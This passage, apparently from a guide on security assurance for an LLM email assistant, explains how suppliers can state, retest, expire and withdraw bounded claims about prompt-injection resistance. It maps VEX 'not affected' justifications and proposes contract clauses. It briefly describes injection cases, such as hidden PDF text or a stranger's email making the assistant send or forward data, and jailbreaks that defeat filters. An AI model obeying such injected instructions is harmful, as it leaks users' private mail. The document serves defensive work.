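The case requires the company to keep paying people to attack the safeguards after release, including with methods they find on social media or buy on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the company must correct this within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk crossed the threshold three months after someone released a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards, so the one-month limit was short enough.

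This works only if attacks are slow. Clymer and colleagues note that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The email assistant can send a customer list in seconds, so its supplier needs a way to switch off sending within minutes.

### VEX and the words "not affected"

Ordinary software has a standard format for short statements about security flaws, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). Programs contain many components written by others, and when someone finds a flaw in one, customers want to know whether the products they use are at risk. A supplier can answer them all with one machine-readable VEX statement.

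*Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, requires each statement to cover exactly one vulnerability and give one status for one or more products: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A VEX document must name its author and carry a version number and dates. A supplier that chooses "not affected" must explain why, either in its own words or with one of five standard justifications. The examples in the table come from CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022).

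| Justification for "not affected" | Example with a listed flaw | Prompt injection in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The component is not present | A product without any Java code doesn't have the Log4j flaw | The assistant contains an LLM |
| The vulnerable code is not present | Programmers added the faulty code in a later version of the component | The weakness isn't in particular lines of code that someone could leave out |
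| The product never runs the vulnerable code | A product uses OpenSSL only for random numbers, so it never runs the code with the Heartbleed flaw | The model runs on every email |
| An attacker can't control the vulnerable code | The product keeps closed the network ports that an attack called EternalBlue needs | Strangers write the emails that the model reads |
| Built-in protection already prevents the attack | A firewall that the user can't change blocks those ports | The filter failed in 9 of 50 tasks |

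The examples with listed flaws work because each flaw has a known location and needs known conditions. An engineer can check whether the product includes the component and whether it calls the faulty code, and a "no" to either question rules out every attack on that flaw. None of the five justifications is true of prompt injection in this assistant. CISA reserves the last one, which a supplier with a filter would be most tempted to use, for protection that attackers can't subvert and that completely prevents exploitation by known routes.

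The format would still let a supplier make the claim, because VEX authors may invent their own vulnerability identifiers. A supplier could create one for "prompt injection" and mark the assistant "not affected". But CISA explains that VEX concerns specific known vulnerabilities, and its guide to the justifications excludes chained attacks that involve future or unknown risks. "Fixed" would be false, and "affected" would be accurate for the whole class but uninformative, since it applies to almost any assistant that reads strangers' email.

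Even a correct statement can mislead. The maker of the email assistant could truthfully declare it "not affected" by CVE-2025-32711, because that entry describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A hurried buyer may conclude that no email can make the assistant leak data, although the statement covers only Microsoft's flaw.

VEX is more useful for a specific attack method. If the testers found that instructions in a PDF's hidden text made version 4.2 send email, the supplier could give that flaw an identifier, mark version 4.2 "affected" and advise customers to require approval for sending. It should mark version 4.3 "fixed" only if the assistant no longer passes hidden text to the model. A filter that only recognises the testers' wording is not a fix, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

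Researchers have begun to adapt the format to AI. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (Radanliev, 2026) describes software that compares an agent's components with lists of known flaws and then checks which components run. Radanliev points out that "not affected" can mean that a component is absent, that it never runs or that a policy blocks the attack. A buyer should treat these differently, because someone can quickly change a policy. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate format for AI safety hazards but describes it as needing more research.

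A VEX statement is only its author's assertion. An interviewee in *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) points out that the only way to disprove a "not affected" entry is to build a working attack. An entry can also become false without anyone noticing if somebody later removes the protection it relies on, as the documentation for DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, warns.

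### Changes that require a new test

When one of the listed changes occurs, a bounded claim should lapse until the supplier has retested the system and issued a new version of the claim. The table lists the suggested minimum retest for each kind of change.

| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The new model may obey instructions that the old one ignored | A new adaptive test with the filter on and off |
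| New system prompt | The model may treat outside text differently | All saved attacks, then an adaptive test if any result gets worse |
| New tool or permission | An injected instruction can do new kinds of harm | An adaptive test aimed at the new tool, alone and combined with the old ones |
| New filter version or setting | The filter may let through attacks it used to block, or block ordinary mail | An adaptive test, plus the 100 ordinary requests |
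| New source of text, such as calendar entries | The text may bypass the filter | A code-word check on the new route, then attacks through it |

The saved attacks include the 300 emails and everything that worked for the specialists. They take little time to run, and any attack that succeeds is a clear warning, though a run with no successes is only weak evidence that the control works.

The evidence behind a claim determines which changes matter. A new model voids a claim based on attack results, but not one based on a design that disables sending while the assistant reads outside mail, because that design protects against any model's mistakes. A new tool is a greater danger to that design, since it may offer another way to send data.

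The claim needs an expiry date even if the product does not change, because attackers share and improve their methods. There is no formula for choosing the date, but three months matches the testing interval in AIUC-1 and is probably reasonable for a product that many people attack. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) lets an author reaffirm a VEX status by updating only its timestamp. That may be enough when the status depends on a component still being absent from the product, but the supplier should not extend a claim about attackers without another test.

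Monitoring can show that a claim has stopped being true before its expiry date. Nightly checks can catch configuration drift, and a sudden rise in blocked emails may mean that someone is practising an attack. David C advises organisations to establish what normal use looks like and log enough to notice departures from it, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Such logs contain customers' private mail, so the supplier also has to protect them and decide when to delete them.

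Successful attacks are the hardest to notice, because an unauthorised message comes from the company's own account and may look like any other. The supplier can compare outgoing messages with users' requests, or show users a daily list of what the assistant sent in their name.

### Withdrawing a claim after a successful attack

Suppose a customer reports that an email from a stranger made the assistant forward a contract. The supplier should first limit the damage by blocking the assistant from sending messages or by requiring approval for each one. It should also mark the claim "under investigation" the same day, as a VEX author would, because finding the cause may take weeks.

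The supplier then has to find out whether the attack contradicts the claim. If the attacker was an expert who sent 150 emails, the claim may still be accurate, because the supplier already reported in it that skilled attackers succeed in some tasks. The customer has still suffered just as much. But if anyone can copy one email from a website and make it work in most tasks, the claim is wrong and the supplier must withdraw it.

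A withdrawal notice should identify the claim and the affected versions, describe the failure without explaining how to exploit it, and state what customers should do now. The supplier should send it to everyone who received the claim, including any certifier or insurer that relied on it. The old claim should stay online, marked "withdrawn" with the date at the top, so that a buyer who saved a copy can find out that it no longer holds.

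After an attack email succeeds, the supplier has to repair the system, test the repaired version against people who know about the attack, and issue a new claim with a new number. Blocking that one email is not enough. The attack stays in the known-failures field until the supplier can show that reworded versions of it also fail.

### What to write into the contract

A buyer may want the supplier to guarantee that the assistant is free of prompt injection. A careful supplier will refuse, and a careless one will sign. Such a guarantee might help the buyer recover money after an attack, but it does nothing to prevent one. The buyer can get more practical protection by attaching the bounded claim to the contract and adding duties that someone can check:

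1. Accuracy. The supplier confirms that the claim is true on the day of signing and that it has disclosed every test of that version, including the bad ones.
2. Changes. The supplier gives notice before it changes anything listed in the claim. Urgent security repairs can't wait, so for those it gives notice the same day.
3. Incidents. The supplier reports any successful attack on a live system within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, even if the attack happened at another customer.
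4. Evidence. The buyer may read the full test report and test its own installation, or appoint someone to do so.
5. Lapse. If the claim expires or the supplier withdraws it, the buyer may switch off the affected functions, pay less while they are off, and leave without penalty if no new claim arrives by an agreed date.
6. Listed flaws. The supplier issues VEX statements for flaws in the product's components. CISA notes that contract terms can require this.

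The clause on changes could read: "The supplier will give 14 days' notice before changing the model, system prompt, tools, permissions or filter in the customer's installation. The attached claim lapses when the change takes effect. The supplier will issue a new claim, based on new tests, before it describes the changed system as protected against prompt injection." A lawyer will need to fit this to the rest of the contract and local law.

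When another company hosts the model, the supplier can keep these promises only if that company gives it the same notice of changes, or at least the right to stay on a fixed version for a few months. The buyer should ask to see that contract term.

A contract can also discourage honesty by accident. If the supplier pays a large penalty for every claim it withdraws, its staff have a reason to decide that an attack doesn't count. A better contract penalizes late reports but not prompt ones, and covers compensation for actual losses in a separate clause.

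Buyers with enough influence can ask for more. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing requirements for frontier AI in their purchasing rules, with stricter ones for areas such as health and defence. A small company buying one email assistant will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it can still ask for the filled-in template before it signs. If the supplier can't provide one, the company can keep the assistant's ability to send email switched off.
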